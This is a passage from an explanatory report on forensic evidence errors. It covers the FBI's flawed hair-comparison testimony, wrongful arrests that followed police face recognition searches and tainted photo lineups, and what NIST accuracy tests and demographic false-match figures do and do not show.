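Nine of the 80 declared matches, about 11 percent, were wrong. That share is different from the false positive rate, and it depends partly on which hairs the police submit. If detectives had sent in hairs only from innocent suspects, every match would have been wrong, however good the examiners were. The false positive rate is the share of different-source hairs that examiners wrongly matched, so calculating it also requires the number they correctly excluded. With the same 9 wrong matches, the rate would be 1 percent (9 in 900) if they had correctly excluded 891 hairs, and 50 percent (9 in 18) if they had correctly excluded only 9.

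The Justice Department argued in 2016 that no one could calculate a false positive rate from the study because it did not report the number of correct exclusions. PCAST agreed, but replied that the share of false associations in real cases was far more important. Its 2017 addendum repeats the 11 percent figure and gives no other rate.

The study's abstract allows a rough estimate. Besides the 80 associations, at least 66 hairs were unsuitable or gave inconclusive results, which leaves at most 24 that examiners could have excluded. Even if all 24 exclusions were correct, examiners wrongly matched 9 of the 33 different-source hairs on which they reached a conclusion, or 27 percent. If we assume that the other 66 were also different-source hairs and count them too, the rate is 9 in 99, or about 9 percent. The sample was small and not random, so neither figure establishes the error rate of hair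 comparison. But both are thousands of times higher than the rate implied by the 1974 study.

Hair examiners dispute that the nine were errors. OSAC's members say that microscopy had worked as intended and DNA had merely distinguished the hairs further. They also point out that nobody knew the true sources, because the hairs came from real cases. That leaves the other 71 associations uncertain, but a DNA exclusion is enough to show that a hair did not come from the person the examiner had linked it to. The subcommittee conceded that the error rate was unknown but said this did not make the discipline less scientific. PCAST answered that without evidence about false positives, hair comparison had no scientific foundation.

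### What the FBI knew, and whom it taught

The FBI had plenty of warning. Gaudette himself wrote in the 1970s that an examiner should say only that a person could be the source of a hair. In 1985 the bureau hosted the international meeting on hair comparison where De Forest complained, and senior FBI representatives there accepted that examiners could not identify a unique source. The bureau adopted no formal guidance afterward. In 1991, after a complaint, managers advised against the phrase "perfect match," but an FBI examiner still tried to say "match" at O.J. Simpson's trial in 1995, and the judge stopped him.

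The Justice Department had also set up a task force in 1996 to deal with cases involving exaggerated testimony from the FBI Laboratory, according to *Department of Justice Task Force Review of the FBI Laboratory* (2014), by the department's Office of the Inspector General. Consultants the FBI later hired to explain the hair testimony blamed weak leadership and overconfident laboratory managers.

Over 25 years, several hundred state and local examiners attended the FBI's two-week courses, which included some of the same flawed language. Course notes kept by Joyce Gilchrist, an examiner who testified in four cases on the registry's list, suggest that the FBI taught her to get around the ban on identifying a hair's source by saying how rarely she had seen hairs from different people match.

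The limited evidence suggests that state testimony was better than the FBI's. Cole and colleagues found overstatements in 39 percent of the exoneration cases with state or local witnesses. The Texas Forensic Science Commission, which worked from trial transcripts, found them in 25 of 58 cases. State examiners may have been more cautious than the FBI examiners who taught them, but both figures are alarming on their own.

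### After the headlines

In 2013 an accreditation body encouraged crime laboratories to review their old hair cases but did not require it, according to the National Institute of Justice. The FBI urged the states to do the same in 2015. By December 2023, Cole and colleagues knew of reviews in no more than 17 states, none of which had published results.

The last public figures on the FBI's own review date from 2018, when 3,499 cases had met the criteria and reviewers had checked 2,213 transcripts and reports. As of the registry's 2023 study, the FBI had not announced that the work was finished, published a final report, or released the transcripts or the names of the cases. Hair comparison continues, and the FBI now uses it alongside DNA testing. One state crime laboratory's *Technical Procedure for Microscopic Hair Analysis* (2024), revised in 2025, still covers comparisons between crime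 scene hairs and known samples.

The Justice Department promised to notify the affected defendants and to offer free DNA testing if a court ordered it or a prosecutor asked. In federal cases, it also promised not to argue that a prisoner had missed a deadline. But most of the trials were in state courts, where each state could decide whether to do the same. Gerald Murphy, on death row in Florida, was still trying to overturn his conviction because of hair evidence in late 2023, according to the American Judges Association's *Junk Science* (2023).

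Cole and colleagues could confirm that six people on the registry's list had been part of the FBI review, including George Perrot in Massachusetts and Joseph Sledge in North Carolina. There may be others, but the vast majority of the 257 defendants in the 2015 announcement have not been exonerated. Many of them may be guilty. Without the case names, outside researchers cannot find out how many have had the hair tested.

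## How does a face search lead police to the wrong person?

Dentists and hair examiners usually compared a trace with a suspect detectives already had in mind, but police more often use a face search to find a suspect. They give the software a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, and it searches a collection of identified photographs, called the gallery, for the most similar faces. The software can return similar faces even when the right person is not in the gallery, so police departments commonly tell officers to treat a result only as a lead. Innocent people have still gone to jail, mostly because officers checked the result by asking again whether two faces looked alike.

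The arrest of Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, is unusually well documented. Many of the details come from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, and a private law firm filed in his lawsuit. It is one side's account, but it quotes the police's notes and warrant.

### From the picture to a name

Late on November 2, 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next morning an officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. The man's face was blurry, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera in both pictures. Dillon's lawyers believe that police used these pictures for the face search, although they could have copied the video.

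Face recognition software turns each face into a set of numbers, called a template, and measures how close two templates are. A poor picture produces a poor template. OSAC, the body that drafts forensic standards, advises that current systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the centers of the eyes, and that 64 is enough only in ideal conditions. An analyst can measure this distance before searching and reject a bad picture. The lawyers allege that Sergeant James Walters, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office analyst who ran this search, did not check the picture's quality.

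Analysts, or the software itself, may also resize or enhance a picture before the search. Brightening a dark face may help, but an edit that adds detail the camera never recorded makes the software search for a partly invented face. Keeping the original and a record of every change would let someone else repeat the search without the edits. Dillon's lawyers do not allege any editing in his case.

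The gallery of photographs that police search matters as much as the picture they submit. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) reported that the search in Dillon's case used the system that the Pinellas County sheriff runs for the whole state. By 2022 it held more than 38.5 million images, including mugshots and driver's license photographs. A gallery that large is more likely than a small one to contain the culprit, but it is also more likely to contain an innocent person who closely resembles him.

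The software gives each comparison a similarity score, which some systems show as a percentage. The score measures how close the two templates are on the software's own scale, so 93 percent does not mean a 93 percent chance that the pictures show the same person. Several people in a large gallery may score about as high. Police can set a threshold below which the software reports no match. With a high threshold, a search can return no candidates, but the threshold will not remove a very good lookalike.

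Police sometimes keep searching after a face search finds no match. After an armed robbery at a cellphone repair shop, New Jersey's state police analysts searched for the suspect and found no match, according to Inquest's *Tech Won't Fix Eyewitness Identification*. As careful analysts should, they reported this and offered to search again with a better picture. Detectives instead sent the raw footage to the New York Police Department, whose analysts extracted several images, ran them through the department's own databases and reported Francisco Arteaga as a match.

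When a search produces results, the software returns a list of candidates, which may include dozens or hundreds of faces. At most one person on the list is the culprit, and often nobody is. A human analyst then decides whether any of the faces is worth passing on. This is the kind of subjective comparison that PCAST wanted researchers to test, and Dillon's lawyers cite an average error rate of about 30 percent for professional examiners on simulated searches. A second analyst who did not know the first one's choice could catch some of these errors.

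Walters emailed his result to Scott O'Connell, the officer leading the investigation. O'Connell wrote in his notes that the photographs "revealed a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon." Dillon's lawyers allege that Walters mentioned no other candidates, no other scores and no problem with the picture. They allege this "upon information and belief," which means they have grounds to think it true but cannot yet prove it.

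The sheriff's office had left out such information before. In 2015, one of its analysts sent detectives the photograph and criminal record of Willie Allen Lynch as the likely seller of $50 worth of crack cocaine, although the software had given the match a low confidence rating. The detectives later admitted that they had not received the other candidates' pictures. The analyst testified that she did not understand how the algorithm worked. Lynch maintained that the match was wrong.

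### Why a witness picks the lookalike

O'Connell phoned Dillon the day he received the match. As Dillon remembers the call, he told O'Connell that he lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles from the restaurant, and had never visited Jacksonville Beach. He also described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell answered that he had the mugshot and the video in front of him and was convinced.

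Evidence unrelated to faces also suggested that Dillon was the wrong man. The restaurant manager had told O'Connell that the suspect was a regular customer, which was very unlikely for Dillon, who lived five hours away. License plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. This was weak evidence by itself, since he could have borrowed a car, but it was consistent with the rest. The suspect also seemed to have ordered his food online or by phone, so McDonald's may have had his account details, but according to the lawyers, O'Connell never asked for them.

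He asked for a photo lineup instead. In January 2024 another officer showed the manager six photographs, one of Dillon and five of "fillers," people police knew to be innocent. She wrote that she was "100% percent sure" that the man was Dillon.

The manager had seen the man several times and should have been a better witness than most, but she still chose the wrong person. Dillon's lawyers object that she had not watched the man approach the girl. That seems a minor weakness, because police needed somebody who knew his face.

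A face search probably leads witnesses to the wrong person because it selects people who look like the culprit. An innocent man suspected because of an anonymous tip has no particular reason to look like the culprit, and a witness who guesses among six photographs will pick him about one time in six. When the software selects an innocent man, the officer chooses the other photographs for their resemblance to him, so they will usually look less like the culprit than he does. A witness who picks the closest face will then tend to pick him, however fairly the officer runs the lineup.

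A lineup identification can be much weaker evidence when face-search software found the suspect. In an invented example, witnesses pick the real culprit from a lineup 80 percent of the time. If they would pick an innocent man found through a tip 10 percent of the time, they are eight times as likely to pick the suspect if he is guilty as if he is innocent. If they would pick an innocent lookalike found by the software 60 percent of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.3, and the identification gives police almost no new evidence.

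Detroit police have arrested the wrong person after a face search three times that we know of. In January 2020 they arrested Robert Williams after software wrongly linked him to a suspect and a witness then picked him out of a photo lineup with five fillers. Police offered no other evidence for the warrant, according to *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (Wessler, 2024). They held Williams for about 30 hours. The department had arrested Michael Oliver in the same way six months earlier, and in February 2023 it arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking.

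Detroit's policy, adopted in September 2019, warned officers in capital letters that a search result was not a positive identification. It told them to investigate further, which an officer could reasonably take to include holding a lineup. After Woodruff's case became public, the police chief acknowledged that moving straight from a search to a lineup could "taint the photo lineup." On this point he agreed with Wessler, an ACLU lawyer who represented Williams and campaigns for bans on the technology. Williams sued in 2021, and the settlement bars Detroit officers from requesting an arrest warrant based only on a search result and a lineup.

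Sometimes an officer adds to the pressure on a witness to pick the person the software suggested. Detectives near St. Louis had a blurry image of a man in a surgical mask and a hood who had attacked a security guard, and software suggested Christopher Gatlin. The guard remembered little. He narrowed six photographs to two, Gatlin's and another man's, and chose the other man. The lead detective told him to "think about the characteristics" of his attackers, including hair and complexion, and had him cover the tops of the heads in the pictures with his hand. The guard switched to Gatlin, and the detective said "OK!"

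Yu and Wessler of the ACLU count at least seven wrongful arrests that resulted from tainted lineups. We can't tell from this count how common the problem is, because when a witness rejects the software's suggestion, there is normally no wrongful arrest to count. Gary Wells, a leading researcher on eyewitnesses, argues that police should not charge anyone based only on a face search and an eyewitness identification.

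### The warrant and the arrest

According to Dillon's lawyers, O'Connell did nothing more on the case for six months, then applied for a warrant on July 31, 2024. A judge signed it the next day. The application quoted the "93% match" and described Dillon as "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology," as though these were two separate pieces of evidence.

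O'Connell did not tell the judge about the license plate search, Dillon's denial or his scar. He also left out that the manager had called the man a regular customer, that Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, and that the police department's own policy described search results as "strictly investigative leads." Prosecutors and judges are supposed to catch weak cases at this stage, but they can weigh only what the officer discloses.

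By the time police make an arrest, almost nobody is left to catch the mistake. When a Lee County deputy came to Dillon's home on August 26, 2024, Dillon's wife said he had never been to the place. The deputy replied that the investigation was "all Jacksonville." Dillon spent the night in jail on a charge of luring a child, and he borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charge in October, and Jacksonville Beach promoted O'Connell to corporal in December.

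Each agency involved has blamed someone else. Jacksonville Beach police said prosecutors alone decide whether a warrant goes forward. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said that if an officer brought him only a search hit as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office." The Pinellas sheriff's office said that results are "never 'matches'" and that the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong.

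These answers don't quite fit the case, because O'Connell had an eyewitness as well as a hit, and many officers would call that corroboration. Prosecutors in Jacksonville apparently still do. In March 2026, police arrested Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, for a car theft after Waters's own office ran a search. The State Attorney's Office said that an 85 percent match and two eyewitness identifications had established probable cause, Action News Jax reported. Richardson had been at work about 400 miles away. He spent nearly three months in jail, and according to Dillon's lawyers he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

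Dillon sued in June 2026 and amended the complaint in July, dropping the Pinellas sheriff. The remaining defendants are the city of Jacksonville Beach, O'Connell, Walters and Sheriff Waters. Dillon is asking for damages, a jury trial and an order requiring written safeguards.

O'Connell told the judge that he had used face recognition, but Detective Andrew Bartholomew of Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, did not. Bartholomew accused Randal Quran Reid of stealing designer purses and attributed the identification to "a credible source." Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that the source was Clearview AI, a private face recognition company. A detective in Baton Rouge then used Bartholomew's identification to get a second warrant.

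Police near Atlanta arrested Reid the day after Thanksgiving in 2022. He had never been to Louisiana. He spent six days in jail before his lawyer pointed out physical differences between him and the thief, and the sheriff's office later paid him $200,000 without admitting fault. The office had also obtained and then recalled warrants against two other people for the same theft. None of the affidavits mentioned face recognition, and the same judge had signed all the warrants.

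### Angela Lipps

The case that sent Angela Lipps of Tennessee to jail involved a more basic mistake. A woman had used a fake ID in a series of bank frauds around Fargo, North Dakota, in the spring of 2025. Police in neighboring West Fargo ran the photograph on the ID through their own face recognition software, which pointed to a picture of Lipps on social media. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reported the chief's later statement that Fargo's detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched with surveillance photographs of the woman. A criminal can put anybody's face on a fake ID, so even perfect software could only have found the person in the picture, who need not be the person using the ID.

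The woman on the surveillance footage differed from Lipps in build, facial features and tattoos, according to Lipps's complaint, which ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) summarizes. West Fargo police had a similar case and decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone, but Fargo detective Lucas Heck sought a warrant.

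*Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026) gives the police department's timeline. Prosecutors charged Lipps on July 1, 2025, and a judge issued a warrant and authorized her extradition. Officers arrested her in Tennessee on July 14, and she reached the jail in North Dakota on October 30. The chief said his department did not learn she was in custody until December 5. A week later, her lawyer told prosecutors about evidence that might clear her, including bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. She was free by Christmas Eve.

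Lipps was in jail for 163 days, counting to Christmas Eve, which most accounts round up to six months. It is unclear whether the software caused all of her time in jail. She spent 108 of those days in Tennessee, where, according to her complaint, authorities held her until they had resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. FindLaw attributes the delay to her attempt to fight extradition. Both explanations could be true. She could not pay the $100,000 bond in North Dakota, and she lost her home and car while in jail.

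Fargo's chief, Dave Zibolski, at first defended the investigation, pointing out that a prosecutor and a judge had found probable cause. On March 24, 2026, he admitted errors and apologized for the damage to the community's trust. He did not apologize to Lipps because the investigation was still open. He said he had found no sign of malicious conduct, only "maybe a lack of knowledge," according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026). He also barred his officers from using other departments' face recognition software.

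Lipps sued the city and Heck in September 2026 for $10 million. Fargo denies all her allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the case so that she cannot bring it again, Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026) reported on December 2. She has still not been formally cleared. When prosecutors dropped the charges, police said it was "not definitive" whether she had taken part. Her lawyer told Ratanpal (2026), in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, that officials had never acknowledged her innocence.

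### Searches by outsiders, and better evidence ignored

Fargo detectives relied on a search they had not run and did not understand. Maryland police knew even less about the search that led them to Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma.

In December 2019 and January 2020, somebody impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to Crimedex, an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through face recognition software and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told Montgomery County police that Williams had been identified "using facial recognition software," but not who ran the search or how. The investigator told police in the other two counties only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in Montgomery County's investigation.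 A detective reading that could easily have thought that another police force had identified her.

The detectives compared the photographs and thought the women looked similar. They did not investigate whether Williams had been in Maryland or look into the name on a fraudulent check the thief had used. In June 2021 Williams went with her daughter on a food delivery to a military base, and guards who checked her ID found the warrants. She spent six months in jail in Oklahoma and Maryland. When prosecutors dropped the last charges, officials released her in December without a phone or money, halfway across the country from home. In April 2026 the ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest* project sent complaints to the three police departments, asking for apologies and a ban on relying on searches by outsiders.

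Other detectives ignored better evidence than the software's match, or did not wait for it. After a man smashed a Detroit teacher's phone, the teacher identified him as a former student called Terry, but police dropped that lead when the software suggested Michael Oliver. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks after a face search of another fake ID, without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. Parks had a receipt that placed him 30 miles away.

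Officers also overlooked differences they could have seen without any investigation. Oliver had tattoos on his arms and above his left eyebrow, and the attacker did not. Prosecutors argued that he could have gotten them in the two months before his arrest. According to Yu and Wessler, Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in April 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man they were looking for. A face search doesn't compare anything below the neck, so an officer who looks only at the two faces can miss differences in height, weight, or tattoos on the body.

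People arrested on warrants from other states have tended to be held longer. Lipps, Richardson and Kimberlee Williams each spent months in jail, while Detroit held Woodruff for 11 hours, Robert Williams for about 30 and Oliver for three days. Extradition can take weeks, during which the detective who could check an alibi is hundreds of miles away and may not know the suspect is in custody.

### Counting the arrests

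The ACLU knew of seven wrongful arrests in April 2024, 14 in April 2026 and 15 that June. The fifteenth is evidently Richardson's, which became public between the last two counts. Adding his case would also explain why the group went from reporting "at least seven" tainted lineups to "more than half" of 15. FindLaw gave a looser figure of at least a dozen. News4Jax's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO* (2026) attributed a figure of more than two dozen since 2019 to Dillon's attorneys, although the ACLU's announcement of the lawsuit gave 15. The figure of 15 is safer because the people arrested are named.

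Dillon's complaint gives the dates of arrest and first publicity for 13 of the 15 people. The other two are Dillon and Jason Killinger, whom police arrested in Reno, Nevada, in September 2023.

| Person | Police who sought the arrest | Arrested | Became public | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | February 2019 | December 2020 | 22 |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit | July 2019 | July 2020 | 12 |
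| Robert Williams | Detroit | January 2020 | June 2020 | 5 |
| Kimberlee Williams | Three Maryland counties | June 2021 | April 2026 | 58 |
| Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis | August 2021 | January 2025 | 41 |
| Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland transit police | March 2022 | February 2023 | 11 |
| Randal Quran Reid | Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | November 2022 | January 2023 | 2 |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit | February 2023 | August 2023 | 6 |
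| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | Phoenix | October 2024 | January 2026 | 15 |
| Trevis Williams | New York City | April 2025 | August 2025 | 4 |
| Angela Lipps | Fargo | July 2025 | March 2026 | 8 |
| Beau Burgess | Orlando | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 |
| Jalil Richardson | Jacksonville | March 2026 | June 2026 | 3 |

Gatlin's arrest is easy to misdate because his case became public more than three years later. The median gap between arrest and publicity in the table is eight months, so some arrests from 2026 have probably not surfaced yet. The real delay must be longer, since the table leaves out cases that are still unknown.

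Several people are missing from the ACLU's list for other reasons. They include Alain Vizcay Osorio, who is suing a Kentucky detective, and Harvey Eugene Murphy Jr., who alleges in a lawsuit that Houston police arrested him after a false match and a bad lineup. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) tells the story of a Jacksonville-area man under the name "Nick," who may be someone already counted.

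Arteaga's case is harder to classify because nobody has proved that he was innocent. He said that he had been visiting relatives at the time of the robbery, and a New Jersey appeals court ruled that he was entitled to information about the software that had picked him out. But the records were in New York, and prosecutors successfully argued that New Jersey's courts could not order their release. After nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, he pleaded guilty, which makes it unlikely that anyone will prove his innocence.

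The true total is almost certainly higher than 15. Defendants cannot challenge a search they never hear about, and an affidavit that cites "a credible source" gives them no reason to suspect one. When prosecutors drop a case early, no lawyer has the chance to ask at trial how police found the suspect. Most people are presumably glad to have it over, and suing takes money and a willing lawyer. Kimberlee Williams's case became public nearly five years after her arrest, when the ACLU took it up.

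Police do not routinely report how many face searches lead to arrests, or how many of those arrests are wrong, so the 15 known cases do not show how often the searches lead to a wrongful arrest. Supporters of the technology called Robert Williams's arrest an isolated mistake, and 15 is a small number beside the nearly one million searches that Clearview AI said in 2023 it had run for American police. But that comparison counts only the errors that have come to light.

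## What do accuracy tests of face recognition measure, and what do they miss?

The best evidence on how often face recognition software makes mistakes comes from NIST, the federal laboratory that also reviewed bite-mark comparison. Its large, independent tests show that the best software can find one clear photograph among millions with very few errors. But those low error rates come from good photographs and strict match thresholds. Police often search with poor pictures, sometimes with no threshold, and leave a person to choose among the results.

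### How NIST tests a search

NIST runs its evaluations partly to help police and other agencies decide where and how to use face recognition, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*. Companies voluntarily submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the companies never see, so they can't tune a product to the test. This is the software equivalent of the black-box studies that PCAST wanted for human examiners.

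NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes how the laboratory measures two kinds of error with two sets of probe images. Everyone in the first set has another photograph in the gallery. The miss rate is the share of these searches in which the software fails to return the right person with a score at or above the threshold. Nobody in the second set is in the gallery, so the software should return no one. The false positive rate is the share of these searches in which it returns anyone. This rate is per search, not per pair of pictures.

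NIST also publishes miss rates without any threshold, which it considers the right measure for police investigations. Without a threshold, the software returns a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores, and a person reviews them. If the culprit is not in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, so the false positive rate is 100 percent. Police searches have historically worked this way, according to NIST. The tiny false positive rates in the headlines come from searches with a threshold, which suit jobs like boarding aircraft, where nobody checks most of the results.

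### How much the software has improved

Face recognition has become much more accurate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports NIST's 2025 results for searches of 1.6 million mugshots. The best algorithm returned a wrong person in about 1 in 300 searches for people who were not in the gallery, and it missed about 1 in 2,000 of the people who were. Errors on this task had fallen fivefold since 2020, and NIST has found that errors halved about every two years over several decades. By March 2026, the best software for comparing two mugshots missed 1 true match in 500 at a threshold that allowed one false match per million comparisons.

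The companies' results are still improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including one with a gallery of 12 million people. It also said its errors in matching border photographs to visa photographs had fallen by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry. The announcement gives rankings but not error rates, so it doesn't show how many searches still fail.

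In *Face Recognition*, a talk he gave in June, NIST's Patrick Grother (2026) showed how current software performs on his own face. He added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people, then searched the gallery with earlier and later pictures of himself, using ten algorithms. A picture in full profile returned the portrait in first place with a high score, and so did one in shadow. Only a few pictures still caused trouble. With one, the portrait did not appear among the first 50 candidates, and with another, only one algorithm found it, in 15th place.

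The demonstration uses one man's photographs, so it can't supply an error rate, but it does rule out the old assumption that software needs a face looking straight at the camera. Grother says a search will succeed every time if the software is recent and among the best, the person is in the gallery in a photograph that is not too old, and the probe image is unaltered and of reasonable quality. Police can buy good software, but they usually don't know whether the culprit is in the gallery, and they can't choose how well a shop's camera caught his face.

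Old gallery photographs matter because many people are first photographed for an identity card when they are young. In a NIST test with 1.6 million border photographs, an algorithm that Clearview AI submitted in 2024 missed 15.5 percent of women and 22.3 percent of men when their gallery photographs had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. Accuracy was highest for people aged 30 to 60.

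### Why a 93 percent score is not a probability

A score like the "93% match" in the Dillon case has meaning only on that software's scale, and each developer creates its own. NIST lists scales that run from 0 to 1, 0 to 100 and 300 to 10,000, and warns that a score on any of them does not give the probability of a match.

Grother uses two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, to show that scores from different algorithms can't be compared directly. An NEC algorithm from 2014 gave the pair a score of 0.562, a Paravision algorithm from 2025 gave it 0.4118, and an IDEMIA algorithm gave it 6,803.72. Paravision's score is lower than NEC's but is much stronger evidence that the photographs show the same person. Pictures of different people score that high on Paravision's scale less than once in two million comparisons, while they reached 0.562 on NEC's old scale about once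 in 500.

The ACLU ran a cruder test, using Amazon's face recognition software to search for members of Congress in a collection of mugshots. The software matched 28 of them to other people. The ACLU had used Amazon's default threshold of 80 percent, and Amazon objected that police should use 99 percent. Amazon was right that 80 percent was too low for police work, but the percentage is a poor guide to whether a match is correct, since all 28 false matches scored at least 80 percent.

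Converting a score into the probability that a match is right takes two more numbers. One is how much more often the score occurs when two pictures show the same person than when they show different people, which forensic scientists call the likelihood ratio. The other is how likely the person was to be the culprit before anyone compared the faces. If police know only that the culprit is one of 10,000 people, a match with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 is still probably wrong. If other evidence had already narrowed the field to two people, a match with the same ratio would be almost certainly right.

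Some forensic laboratories now report likelihood ratios instead of raw scores. This is an improvement, but someone has to calculate the ratio from pairs of pictures already known to show the same person or different people. If those pairs are passport photographs and the case involves a blurry still, the ratio will be wrong.

### Pictures from crime scenes

NIST has been open about this limit. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributed its low error rates mostly to excellent mugshots, which an attendant took of cooperative people. Its poorer test images come from airport lanes and traveler kiosks, according to NIST (2021). These are awkwardly angled, but the traveler is close to the camera and not trying to hide. Even so, the Federation of American Scientists reports that the best mugshot algorithm missed about 1 person in 30 when it searched visa photographs with kiosk pictures,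 about 18 times its miss rate on mugshots. (The comparison uses a mugshot miss rate of 1 in 500, not the 1 in 2,000 above.)

Critics have called NIST's images "overly ideal" for this reason. NIST concedes that it lacks pictures with some kinds of defects, and that poor pictures cause more misses. It replies that false positives are a different matter, because software mistakes people in some groups for one another even in excellent portraits. Both sides are right, since the critics' objection applies to misses and NIST's reply to false positives.

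Poor-quality images can also produce false positives. Grother shows a face of 32 by 24 pixels getting a high score against a sharper picture of someone else. A threshold that police set using good photographs may therefore produce many more false matches when the probe image is tiny. NIST says the effect of poor image quality on false positives depends on the algorithm and is not yet fully understood.

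The most thorough attempt to fill the gap is *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), by Zeno Geradts of the Netherlands Forensic Institute. Geradts used an image generator to create 4,991 imaginary people, balanced across 18 ancestry groups and by gender and age. This gave him a large set of poor-quality pictures for which he knew who each one showed, which is rare with real surveillance footage.

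He made a passport photograph of each person, then placed the person in 13 everyday scenes, such as a street or a shop. He degraded the scenes into security camera stills in which the face was about 64 or 32 pixels wide, and he simulated short video clips from six kinds of camera. He then ran one commercial system used in forensic work and seven open-source ones on 689,484 pairs of pictures. For each kind of picture, he set the threshold so that one in 1,000 pairs showing different people would match.

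At that setting the commercial system missed 13 percent of true matches in the clear scenes, 17 percent in the stills and 44 percent in the video. These were one-to-one comparisons between people of the same ancestry and gender. Searching a gallery is harder, because one false match per 1,000 comparisons would mean about 1,600 wrong candidates from a gallery of 1.6 million similar people. Police would need a far stricter threshold to avoid that, and the system would then miss even more true matches.

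Geradts also noticed that a test can easily leave out the hardest pictures. At its default setting, the commercial system found no face in 22 percent of the images, most of them small. A lower setting reduced this to 3.3 percent. An evaluator who kept the default and scored only the faces the system found would have reported a much better result.

Geradts acknowledges that synthetic faces are an imperfect substitute for real ones. His generator made the people in some groups look too much alike, so he discarded 70 percent of the West African candidates as near-duplicates, compared with 26 percent of the Northern European ones. But when he used his synthetic stills to calibrate likelihood ratios for real surveillance pictures of 130 people, the results were almost as good as when he calibrated with real pictures. Only 0.5 percent of the pairs gave misleading evidence. Geradts wants others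 to repeat the test with different footage, because the cameras were at most 4.2 meters from the face, most of the people were Croatian, and he chose this method after trying several.

In a 2025 experiment on low-quality police images, Maria Cuellar and colleagues lowered the quality of synthetic face images. They found that face recognition software misidentified people with darker skin more often than people with lighter skin, according to Singh and Devi (2026) in *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials*.

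### Who gets the false matches

A small difference in how often software wrongly matches two people can become a large one when it searches a big gallery. NIST gives a hypothetical example with a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which the software wrongly matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million. A search for a woman who is not in the gallery will then return a false match nearly one time in five (slightly less than 20,000 divided by 100,000, because some searches return several false matches). For a man who is not in the gallery, this will happen fewer than one time in 100, even though the gallery has four times as many men.

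In 2019 NIST reported tests of nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images. False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates often differed by a factor of less than 3. The most accurate algorithms have improved since then, but the gaps remain. The Federation of American Scientists found that, among the ten best algorithms in March 2025, false positives were on average about 23 times as common for people born in West Africa as for people born in Eastern Europe, 4.6 times as common for women as for men, and 2.9 times as common for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35.

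Poor photography does not explain these gaps. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares good frontal portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It uses one threshold for everybody, which produces three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. The best algorithm in 2025 wrongly matched about one pair in 50 among West African women over 65, and about one in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

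Critics quote figures like that last ratio, 358, but it needs careful interpretation. NIST has fewer pictures of people in such narrow groups, so the rates are uncertain, and the ratio between them is even more so. NIST also uses country of birth as a substitute for ethnicity, and cameras, lighting and clerical errors may differ between countries. If a visa office files pictures of one woman under two names, a correct match between them will be counted as false.

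The makeup of the gallery can also distort the ratio of false positives between groups. With one algorithm that NIST highlights, searches for East Asian women produced about 200 times as many false positives as searches for Eastern European women. But the gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women, so the software had 3.4 times as many chances to make a false match in the first group. Adjusting for that still leaves a factor of about 60. Another algorithm had no gap larger than a factor of three on the same pictures, so an agency could avoid much of the problem through its choice of software.

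One vendor puts the difference much lower. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation's researchers that in practice his company sees a factor of about 1.5 between racial groups. His figure may not be comparable with NIST's ratios, which come from one collection of pictures and one way of setting the threshold. But Klare gave the figure in a private communication, and no published data accompany it.

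Independent tests on photographs of real people point to a larger gap. On one public collection, Geradts found that the commercial forensic system wrongly matched Indian faces 8.7 times as often as White faces, and Black faces about three times as often. On a second collection, open-source systems made fewer false matches among Black people than average, though still several times more than among White people. The size of the gap depends on the software and the pictures, but White faces had the fewest false matches in all of these tests.

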